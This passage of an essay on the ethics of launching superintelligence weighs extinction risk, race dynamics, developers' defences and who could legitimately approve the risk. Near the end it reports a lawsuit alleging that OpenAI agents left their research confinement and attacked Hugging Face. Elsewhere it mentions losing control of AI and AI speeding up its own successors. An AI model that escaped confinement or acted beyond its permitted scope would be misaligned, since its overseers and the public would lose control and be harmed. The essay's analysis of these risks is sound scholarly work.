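Launching now is then the better choice, although it is five times as likely to kill everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a formula that separates the difference in expected value into two parts. By launching now, the developer gives up 8 percentage points in the chance of surviving to a future worth 0.4, a loss of 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032. In the 90% of cases where humanity survives, the future is better by 0.1, a gain of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The net gain is 0.058. To break even, the early launch would have to lead to a future about 9% better than the later launch would, worth roughly 0.436 instead of 0.4.

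The more dangerous choice could lead to a better future if the safer one would make civilisation permanently worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut that risk from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% by suppressing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. The world without that government is the better choice, since a 99% chance of the full value is better than the certainty of 95% of it. The same reasoning could apply to the ten-year wait if only a permanent surveillance regime could enforce it. If the regime made the future 5% worse, waiting would still be better, at 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 compared with 0.9 for launching now. If it made the future more than about 8% worse, launching now would be better.

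A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same article, suggests that most lasting losses of quality might be severe enough to count as existential catastrophes. If so, the developer should include them in its 10% and 2%, and a separate measure of quality would add little. That seems right for a permanent tyranny but not for a government that is merely stifling.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even pleasant futures could differ enormously in value. They imagine a hundred billion people living freely and happily in a world without war, and argue that this future could still fall far short of the best, perhaps because its people treat conscious machines as property. In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average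 future scores only 0.03, because a low score on any one factor makes the whole product low. A future's value can also be negative if it contains more misery than happiness, which is why a long future looked like a bad gamble to Pettigrew's cautious donor.

On this scale, a future scores 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin flip between the best future and extinction. Anyone who thinks the flip is worse than the pleasant world must score that world above 0.5. If she thinks a 90% chance of the best future doesn't justify a 10% risk of extinction when she could have the pleasant world for certain, she must score it above 0.9. And if the futures that follow the later launch score more than about 0.92, nothing can make the early launch better. So a developer can't use the table to convince people that a gamble with extinction is worthwhile, because people have to judge such gambles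 before they can fill in the table.

### What follows for a developer

MacAskill uses the model to compare problems that people might work on. With his rough figures of 80% for survival and 10% for quality, eliminating the risk of extinction would add 2% of the value of the best future, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Improving surviving futures is probably harder than preventing catastrophe, so he concludes only that the two deserve roughly equal priority. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he adds that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely.

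None of this permits a developer to accept more risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish between hoping for a gamble and choosing it. One prospect can be better than another and still be wrong to bring about, for instance because it is very wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf. MacAskill also wants to slow the development of superintelligence to give people and institutions time to react. He hopes for a "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low and many possible futures remain open. He also suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. Giving a pause an expiry date would address much of the worry that enforcing it would create a permanent regime.

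There is also some reason to expect safer worlds to have better futures. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, a companion to the essays, imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Someone who averts a catastrophe therefore has a 95% chance of having saved the badly run world, and the future she saves is worth only 1.9% on average. Similarly, a world that lets a company launch at a 10% risk when waiting would have cut the risk to 2% is probably making other important decisions badly too.

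An early launch could still lead to a better future, but the developer would need evidence of at least a 9% improvement in something nobody knows how to measure. It would also be judging its own influence. A founder who expects to shape the future wisely might put 0.5 in the first row of the table where an outsider would put 0.3. With the outsider's figure, launching now scores only 0.27.

### Three views of extinction

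These calculations depend on why extinction would be bad, which is disputed. *Equivalence* views hold that it is bad only because of the deaths and suffering involved in going extinct. On these views, if a superintelligence killed everyone, that would be the worst massacre possible, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. If the superintelligence instead used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, someone with an equivalence view would have no objection.

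On *further-loss* views, the peaceful ending would be a tragedy too, because it would prevent the lives, friendships, discoveries and works of art that might have followed. *Pro-extinctionists* think a world without people would be better than one with them, often because of the suffering in human lives or the damage humans do to nature. Almost all of them still reject killing people to bring this about.

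All three groups therefore condemn a launch that kills everyone, but they disagree about the running example. For someone with an equivalence view, the reason to wait is only as strong as the gap of 32 million expected deaths. Someone with a further-loss view has an overwhelming reason to wait, unless the early launch would lead to much better futures. A pro-extinctionist who rejects killing would object to both a 2% and a 10% risk, but only because of the people who might die.

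On a further-loss view, what a superintelligence does after killing us also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse define extinction as the disappearance of humanity without a morally valuable successor. By that definition, a superintelligence that killed all 8 billion of us and then built a flourishing civilisation of conscious machines would not have caused extinction. A developer using this definition could report a lower extinction risk for the same number of expected deaths, so people need to know which definition a reported figure uses.

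A machine with worthless goals might be worse than a plague. In *Supplement*, MacAskill suggests there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. After a plague, aliens could still put that region to good use, but a machine that spread through space might occupy it first.

### Whether people who never live can complain

Contractualists can't appeal to further losses so easily, because somebody must have a personal reason to object. Finneron-Burns argues that the people who would never be born have none. To wrong someone is to ignore her interests, and a person who never exists bears no burden. She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not one of them. Johann Frick agrees that merely possible people have no complaint. He thinks extinction is wrong because of what it would mean for humanity as a whole.

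One reply is that never existing is equivalent to living a life that is neither good nor bad, so a person who would have been happy loses something by not existing. But then every child anyone could have conceived has a complaint. Almost no act could be justified to all of them, which is another version of the problem of paralysis.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, prefer a reply from Derek Parfit's last paper. Parfit argued that existing can be good for a person even though not existing would not have been worse for her. If humanity survives, future people who are glad to be alive will have a reason to reject a principle under which they would never have lived. Because they exist in that outcome, the argument doesn't rely on complaints from people who never exist. Most of us already reason this way about miserable lives. If a child would suffer terribly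 all her life, we think her suffering is a reason not to conceive her, although nobody benefits if we refrain.

Beard and Kaczmarek add that possible people's claims need not be equivalent to those of existing people. Without some such limit, their view would imply that a couple who chose to stay childless treated a possible child almost as badly as if they had let a real one die.

Their reply lets contractualists count possible people, but it gives those people little influence over the launch decision. Since contractualists compare complaints one at a time, a trillion possible people count for no more than the one with the strongest complaint. At most, someone who might live a thousand years from now can complain that launching early lowered the chance of anyone being alive in her time by 8 points. The healthy child, who already exists, also loses about 8 points.

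The timing of a launch also affects who will be born. People would meet different partners and conceive at different moments, so after a few generations an early launch and a late one would lead to almost entirely different populations. A woman born into a mediocre future after an early launch could not say that she would have been better off if the developer had waited, because she would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that reflecting on it gives us plausible grounds to deny that we must improve the far future, even if doing so would be vastly better.

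If he is right, possible people provide a weaker reason for waiting than Bostrom's totals suggest, but also a weaker justification for launching. A developer that endangers living people to bring about a better far future cannot say that future people would be worse off without the launch, since without it those people would not exist.

### Jonas and the wager

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain, without relying on the complaints of possible people, why humanity must go on. He thought ethics for a technological age needed a new rule, that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake "in the hazards of action" (in the translation quoted by the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*).

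Jonas accepted that almost everything we do gambles to some extent with other people's interests. He thought technology had changed the scale of the gamble, because our power now grows much faster than our ability to foresee its effects, and small decisions add up to changes nobody planned. He argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that seeking knowledge to match this power is a duty in its own right.

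Jonas allowed that a political leader may sometimes risk a nation's existence, but only to avert a supreme evil such as annihilation or enslavement, never to achieve a supreme good. He argued that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. He seems to have meant this exception for nations and not for humanity. A leader in an emergency can presume that the nation would agree, but nobody can presume that future people agree never to exist.

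Philosophy World Democracy explains that, for Jonas, the duty to keep humanity in existence does not depend on anyone's rights or on getting anything in return. People who can take responsibility must make sure that others who can do so will exist after them. Jonas can therefore condemn even a painless extinction that wrongs no particular person.

Jonas would have rejected the trade in the table, because its only advantage is a better future for the survivors. He would probably also have rejected an early launch for the sake of the cures, because humanity has always lived with mortality, though a developer could call 170,000 deaths a day a supreme evil. He also forbade staking humanity's "essence", so he could not have accepted every means of enforcing a pause. A regime that kept people alive by taking away their freedom to think and choose might break that rule.

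One objection to never launching is that every path carries some risk of extinction. With a 1% background risk in each decade, never launching would expose humanity to a 9.6% risk over a century, and the total would pass 10% soon afterwards. If a successful superintelligence would remove the background risk, waiting ten years and then launching carries a total risk of just under 3%. The risk from never launching would exceed that after about 30 years. People who refuse to launch because they don't want to gamble with humanity's existence may therefore be choosing the greater risk of extinction.

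Jonas thought we have a duty to make sure that humanity continues, so he could hardly ignore a danger because it already existed, even if his principle only forbids us to create such dangers. The principle is more useful as a ban on accepting extra extinction risk to improve life for the survivors. It then forbids launching now at 10%, but might permit the later launch if the alternatives were more dangerous.

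### The living as the price

Someone who thinks Jonas is too strict might reply that astronomical stakes override ordinary moral limits. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough value is at stake, rights and personal commitments become insignificant by comparison and we should do what is best. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle and thinks it is false.

His counterexample is Scanlon's case of the worker who is receiving electric shocks during a World Cup broadcast. The enjoyment of enough viewers could add up to more good than sparing one man an hour of agony, but we should still rescue him. Some people would deny that the viewers' enjoyment could ever add up to more, and Mogensen answers them with a series of small steps. Relieving a large crowd of slightly milder pain is better than relieving the worker. Relieving a much larger crowd of pain slightly milder than that is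 better still, and so on until the only harm is missing some football. If each step is an improvement on the one before, the last must be better than the first.

Mogensen thinks that "ought" does not carry over from step to step in the same way, so we can accept that leaving the worker to suffer would produce the better outcome and still think we ought to save him. The case shows that a large enough total does not always decide what we should do. But the case is an imperfect guide to the launch, because people in a better future might gain whole lives rather than an hour of football.

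The life-expectancy calculation gave a launch and a deadly lottery the same score, but the quality calculation can score the lottery higher. If killing 800 million people by lot guaranteed both survival and the better future, the expected value would be 0.5, compared with 0.45 for launching now and 0.392 for waiting. The lottery scores higher because the lives of people now alive hardly affect a total that covers a billion years of history.

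The launch is not as bad as the lottery, but if it is justified by the quality of the far future, it also exposes living people to a risk of death for a benefit that will go mostly to others. The surgery comparison then no longer fits, because a surgeon may not operate on a healthy child, at a 10% risk of killing her, to improve the lives of people who may be born in a thousand years. People such as soldiers and test pilots sometimes accept such risks for later generations, but many non-consequentialists would insist that anyone who bears these risks must volunteer.

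A defender of the gamble can reply that refusing it may lose far more lives than accepting it. If raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point makes room for trillions of good lives, a developer that refuses to endanger anyone may be putting its own moral innocence ahead of those lives. Few non-consequentialists would ignore this reply completely. Most would probably allow a one-in-a-million risk to everyone alive if it raised humanity's chance of survival by a full percentage point, especially since people now alive would be safer too.

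In the running example, however, the reply supports waiting, because launching early lowers humanity's chance of survival by 8 percentage points, or by 7 with the background risk. The developer could use the reply to argue against waiting only if the chance of some other catastrophe during the ten years were above about 8%, and in that case launching now would also save many people who are already alive.

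## Test the defence that someone else would take the risk

Developers who don't want to wait often argue that a rival would take the risk anyway. This argument can mean three things. One developer might say that its launch makes no difference, because a rival would do exactly the same. Another might say that it lowers the total risk, because it is more careful than its rivals and makes them more careful too. A government might say that its launch, however dangerous, is a lesser evil than victory for a hostile state.

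### An identical rival

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist would rather his country did no such research, but if he refuses the job, someone equally brilliant will take it. The weapons will be just as deadly either way, so it is hard to say what harm he does by accepting.

Glover distrusted excuses of this kind. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the whole village goes hungry.

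Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a case closer to the developer's. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the man dies, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

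Two developers with equally dangerous machines are in the gunmen's position. Each can truthfully say that the other would launch anyway, but nobody would be in danger if both held back. Parfit's principle gives less guidance to a developer that has tried and failed to persuade its rival, because everyone would be in just as much danger if it withdrew alone. A theory that looks only at results then gives no reason against the developer's launch. A theory of rights still gives one, since a hired killer can't excuse himself by proving that his client had a second killer waiting. Contractualists would point out that the launch makes nobody's prospects worse but nobody's better either, so the developer can't give the people at risk any reason for it.

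Rivals are also rarely evenly matched. If the remaining developer is six months behind, the leader's withdrawal gives safety researchers six more months and may encourage others to stop.

### A careful developer among careless ones

Suppose the total risk of extinction is 20% without a particular developer and 17% with it. The developer's own systems cause 5 of those 17 percentage points, while its research and example reduce the risk everyone else creates from 20 points to 12. Expected deaths fall by 240 million, from 1.6 billion to 1.36 billion. But the developer, which would otherwise have endangered nobody, now imposes a 5% risk of death on 8 billion people.

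On expected value, taking part is better than staying out. But this result depends on its rivals becoming 8 points safer, which is much harder to measure than the 5 points of risk the developer adds itself. If its rivals became only 4 points safer, the developer would raise the total risk to 21%. It could also do safety research and campaign for better rules without building dangerous systems. That would be better than taking part if it made its rivals more than 3 points safer.

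Someone who agrees with Nozick about rights will object that the developer can't endanger people to stop others from endangering them more. But the usual examples sacrifice one person for others, while here everyone the developer endangers, including the healthy child, becomes safer overall. Unruh's principle greatly weakens the objection because nobody's overall risk rises. The complaint about consent remains, because the developer could have asked people whether they wanted this protection.

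Taking part seems justified under ex ante contractualism, since everyone's chance of survival rises by the same 3 points. Frick's decomposition test, which looks at each step separately, is harder to pass. By the time the developer launches, it may already have published the research that made its rivals safer. The launch then adds 5 points of risk, which the developer has to justify by any further reduction in risk the launch brings, not by the good the company did in earlier years. For an ex post contractualist, people could complain of being killed by the developer if it takes part, or by a rival if it stays out. Breaking the tie by numbers, as Endörfer suggests, would favour taking part.

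Parfit's point about sets of acts applies here too. Suppose there are four developers, and the total risk of death would rise from 17% to 20% if any one of them withdrew. Each can truthfully say that it reduces the risk by continuing, yet together they create all of it. Each may be right to continue while the others do, and still owe everyone an effort to get all four to stop. The people at risk could reasonably reject a rule that excused the developers from that effort, because making it would be a small burden compared with a 17% chance of death.

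### Carlsmith joins and Coxon leaves

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, to join Anthropic. In his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains the move and is frank about the case against it. He puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

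Carlsmith doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify anyone in developing it. He suspects this is true even for a selfish person, who would probably do better if developers spent at least a few more years on safety first. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead, but he adds that this defence has bad versions, such as wanting to be part of the action.

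He joined mainly to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should think and behave. He acknowledges the objection that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that ignore such instructions, but he expects the instructions to matter too and thinks he is well suited to the work. He had written about these systems for years as an outsider, and he also wanted to see first-hand how companies develop them.

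Carlsmith tentatively judges that Anthropic does more good than harm. Anthropic contributes to the race, but he thinks the good an AI company can do by studying the most advanced models, publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour, setting an example to the industry and supporting regulation outweighs that contribution. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

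But Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on that judgment, because one employee can do good in an organisation that does harm overall. This is a weaker claim than the company's own defence. Even if Anthropic raised the total risk from 20% to 21%, a safety researcher who kept it from reaching 22% would have done some good. Carlsmith recognises that taking such a job might still be wrong on other grounds, and relies mostly on his intuition that it isn't.

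He also considers the argument that a developer should follow the rule it would want every developer to follow, which would mean that all of them stop. He replies that some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so they would not stop if Anthropic did. He concludes that Anthropic need not shut down on its own now, but should be ready to join an effort to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He adds that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

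One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for not taking the job, and suggested that Carlsmith work towards an international treaty instead. Carlsmith tells people who want to restrain the industry from outside that companies can help with this too, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger. That is true, but he admits he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do this when it would seriously damage its business.

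Jacob Coxon, 27, left the AI industry in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers see the dangers and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

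Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though it doesn't show that he is right. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed. In a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger said that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence pursue the goals people intend.

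Carlsmith and Coxon agree that the risk is large and that companies should not be free to impose it. They disagree about how competition affects a company with good intentions. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon accused Anthropic of believing it was the only responsible developer and therefore racing to build superintelligence first. A company that thinks this way will see every month of its lead as a gain in safety. But in the example above, the developer lowered the total risk by making its rivals safer. Beating them to superintelligence would not make them safer, and might make them hurry.

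### A hostile winner

People who argue that a hostile state would otherwise win usually have China in mind. Suppose that racing by the United States would raise the risk of extinction from 5% to 15% but lower the chance that a hostile state dominates the world from 50% to 20%. Racing is then worthwhile only for someone who thinks lasting tyranny is more than a third as bad as the death of everyone. Such a person would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to be sure of escaping tyranny. Some people might, but a government that races makes this choice for billions of others. Many of them already live under authoritarian rule, and few would risk everyone's life to end it. Even Jonas's exception for a nation facing enslavement does not seem to cover risking humanity.

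*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not even in the racer's own interest. AGI here means AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. Advocates of racing think that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. The table shows what each choice is worth to one of two rival states, using numbers meant only to rank the results.

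| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with greater dangers and smaller gains | 3 | 1 |

The advocates' figures describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a race between two states from 2 to 1 because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the other side could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, so a lead may not bring domination.

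These changes weaken the case for racing, but in the last row racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The argument against racing therefore also has to show that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If we take the numbers literally and assume that racing would make the rival certain to follow, holding back is better as long as it keeps the chance of the rival racing below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a race between two states could be worth less than 0, and holding back would be better even if the rival were certain to race.

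The strongest argument for speed is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race shortens the time they have to study each generation. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because a test that reveals a danger only helps if the developer can risk stopping. Even perfect alignment would not prevent a rival from starting a war to avoid defeat, or the winner from using an obedient AI to seize power.

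In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a lead in AI so that it could later give up part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes both that the United States would use its lead that way and that China would not attack first. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The triple risk in their title is losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI.

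Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, judging by what it says and does in public. Public evidence can't exclude a secret programme, and Chinese companies are certainly trying to build better models. But a government that uses China to justify a 10-point increase in extinction risk needs better evidence than the existence of a Chinese AI industry. That government could also make a Chinese launch safer without racing. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest sharing alignment research, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

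### What the defence needs

A company's most promising version of this defence is that it reduces the total risk, but the argument should meet three conditions. First, the reduction must be real, and outsiders must check it because the company is not a neutral judge. Second, the company must not add to the race, or it may create the danger it claims to reduce. Third, it must actively support a joint halt or slowdown, because its defence depends on other developers continuing.

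The careful developer's decision to take part can also affect the chance of a joint agreement to reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an agreement that cuts the risk to 2%. The total risk is then 14.6% if the developer stays out, and 12.5% if it takes part and the chance of agreement stays the same. But if taking part strengthens the industry's resistance and lowers the chance of agreement below 16%, the total risk is higher than if the developer had stayed out.

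Anthropic has stated this defence more explicitly than most. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the idea behind the company was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it.

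The first condition is partly met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and the company has since begun working with them. Later that month, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". Evaluators inside Anthropic can help estimate the danger from its own systems, the 5 points in the example, but the defence depends on whether rivals are 8 points safer because Anthropic exists, which those evaluators can't easily tell. Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments. The Next Web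 reports that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its own safety policy in February 2026.

Anthropic does not meet the second condition. Amodei admits that a race to the top works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate. In his September essay, Amodei also said that AI had begun to help build its own successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that this could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

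Anthropic has given some evidence of restraint. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and plans to wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true commercially, but in the running example, six weeks of research at the average pace would reduce a 10% risk only to about 9.8%. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He would say that a company can't give up that much time alone, so the defence depends heavily on how hard the company works for an agreement.

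The record on this third condition is better. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. This was a significant step for people whose careers depend on AI progress, although they asked only for the ability to slow down.

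Amodei went further in September by calling for a slowdown, with limits that democratic countries would agree on first and authoritarian ones would join if possible. But he said this did not mean halting progress, and in November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

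Amodei gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. The first reason counts against a unilateral pause, but not against a verified halt that also binds authoritarian states. Most of the benefits would still be available after a pause, though not to the people who died during it. His confidence about safety is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan yet for superintelligence. Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on the companies, because governments are unlikely to attempt one while the leading developers tell them it can't work.

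## Ask who could have the authority to approve the risk

A developer could get all these calculations right and still have no standing to make the decision. A person has legitimate authority when others have reason to accept their standing to decide, even if those others disagree with the decision. A referee who makes a bad call still has more authority over the game than a spectator who had a better view. The philosopher David Estlund coined the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing more entitles people to rule.

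In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) draws on Estlund and other theorists to ask whether a superintelligence could ever govern legitimately. Most of the same criteria apply to the people who would launch one. They need a mandate, meaning that the people exposed to the risk have given them the power to make such decisions, either directly or through representatives. They also need public reasons, which John Rawls understood as reasons that all citizens can follow and assess. A developer does not provide public reasons by saying that its confidential tests look good, because citizens cannot assess those tests.

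Whoever approves the risk must also be accountable. The political scientist Mark Bovens divides accountability into letting others see what you do, answering to them for it, and facing penalties if you do it badly. Finally, every mandate has limits, so a council elected to run the buses has no authority to declare war.

Legislatures often delegate power to unelected bodies, such as central banks. This works because the legislature can monitor the bank and take the power back. After a failed launch, nobody would be left to do that, and a successful launch might be almost as hard to reverse. Rost argues that citizens could not effectively challenge a ruler that outperformed them at everything, so whoever approves the launch may also be giving away powers that no later vote could recover.

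A developer might prefer Joseph Raz's theory, which doesn't require a mandate. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. But he applies this only where people can judge the authority's performance, and nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so there is no record to judge. The healthy child also has good reason to want the developer to wait.

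### Who counts as affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Critics usually object that the principle has no natural boundary. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the principle, taken strictly, would give the whole world a vote on nearly everything. A worldwide vote is much less strange for a risk of extinction than for a bus timetable, because everyone alive is exposed to the risk.

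A rival principle gives a say only to people whom a decision legally binds, so a state could ignore foreigners whom its decision puts at risk. It would be odd, though, to let someone vote on a tax she has to pay but not on a machine that might kill her.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people with more at stake should have more say. In the running example, this would produce almost a tie. If everyone, including children, voted for their own best chance of reaching the cures, and each vote were weighted by how much the decision changed that chance, the margin between the two sides would equal the difference in expected deaths, only 32 million among 8 billion people. With equal votes, about three-quarters would favour waiting.

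Children are the first difficulty for the all-affected principle. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and somebody else has to speak for the youngest. In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny suggested that parents should cast extra votes on their children's behalf. This would probably strengthen the vote for waiting, because most parents of young children are under 50, but the extra votes would still record the parents' views.

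Future people are harder to include, because whether they exist depends on the decision. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, but such an official cannot consult the people she represents. Giving future people votes would go too far, since the trillions who might live would outvote everyone alive on every question. It seems better to protect them as constitutions protect minorities, by limiting what the living may approve.

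### A company, a state or a group of states

A company's customers and shareholders can't give it permission to endanger anyone else. Outsiders also struggle to hold a company to account. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which should have been confined to a research environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. A court can still impose penalties for that attack, but there would be no court to do so after an extinction. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its experimental testing was under strict control. If both allegations are true, outsiders who relied on the company's word were badly misled.

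A democratic state has a stronger claim to this authority because it has elections, courts and a free press, and it can make a company open its records. But its mandate comes only from its own citizens. The United States contains about 4% of the world's population, so if it approved a launch at a 10% risk, roughly 765 million of the 800 million expected deaths would be in other countries. States sometimes endanger foreigners in self-defence, but earlier access to cures would be a much weaker excuse.

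It isn't clear that Americans have approved the risk either. They vote on many issues at once, and their representatives disagree about this one. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, while the Democrats who won control of Congress in November stress the need to regulate them.

Evan Fox-Decent compares a state to a trustee, which would give it some authority over people who can't vote for it. A trustee's authority comes from a duty to act in people's interests, whether or not they chose the trustee. He and Evan Criddle have extended the idea to international law. It could cover children and foreigners, but a trustee's powers must be revocable, and no one can revoke the power to launch after it has been used.

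A group of states represents more people than a single state does. The United States and China together contain a little over a fifth of humanity, but Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and a government can't approve a risk on its people's behalf if they never gave it permission to. Amodei proposes that democratic countries agree on limits first, which would avoid this problem but leave billions of people unrepresented at the start.

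Even so, an agreement among rival governments would be better than a decision by one of them. Each government would have a motive to check the others' safety claims, and the developer would have to give reasons that a hostile expert could examine. The decision would have better public reasons and more accountability, even if the mandate remained weak.

### A world vote

A vote of all the world's adults comes closest to meeting the tests. Suppose all 5.6 billion vote and 70% approve launching now.

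| | People | Share of humanity | Expected deaths at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in favour | 3.92 billion | 49% | 392 million |
| Adults against | 1.68 billion | 21% | 168 million |
| Children without a vote | 2.4 billion | 30% | 240 million |

Even if every adult voted and 70% were in favour, they would make up just under half of the people exposed. If only two-thirds of adults voted, the 70% in favour would be less than a third of humanity.

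Whoever wrote the ballot could also largely determine the result by including or omitting the option of waiting. 70% might be easy to reach if that option were left out. If it were included and people voted purely on their own chance of living to see the cures, the developer would lose by nearly two to one, because only about 36% of adults are above their early fifties.

In a sense, majorities stake minorities' lives all the time. They vote for governments that build roads and fight wars, and some people who voted against those governments die as a result. A rule that let 30% of voters block the launch would also leave the man of 90 to die because a minority objected to the treatment. The people who vote yes at least accept the same danger themselves.

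Majority rule is easiest to accept when the losers can try to reverse the decision later, as they can with taxes. People outvoted on a catastrophic risk may die before they get that chance. Democracies also usually bar a simple majority from deciding some matters. A vote by 70% of people to confiscate the other 30%'s organs would not give surgeons the authority to operate.

A majority's authority to approve a risk seems to depend on the size of the risk and the alternative. If the risk were one in a million rather than 10%, the expected deaths among the opponents would fall from 168 million to 1,680, and it would be hard to see why a 70% vote could authorise a motorway programme but not the launch. A majority could perhaps even approve a 10% risk if an asteroid were otherwise likely to kill everyone, but it's much more doubtful that it could do so if waiting would reduce the risk to 2%.

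A vote on the launch could also require a majority in each region and each age group. Older voters, for example, could then not outvote people under 40 on a gamble that is bad for most younger people. Older voters would have the same power to reject a long delay, so some deadlocks would be likely.

### Nuclear weapons and neutral countries

Nuclear-armed states have exposed the rest of the world to a catastrophic risk for decades without asking for its consent. Fallout crosses borders, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests in neutral countries.

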